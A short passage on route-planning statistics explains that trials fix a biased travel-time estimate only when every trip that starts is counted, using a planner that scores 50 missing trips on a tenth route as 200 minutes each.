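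These trials correct a bad estimate only if the company counts every trip that starts. If the commuter's planner counts each of the 50 missing trips on the tenth route as 200 minutes until somebody learns what happened, the route's average rises to 27.1 minutes, and the planner returns to the best measured route.
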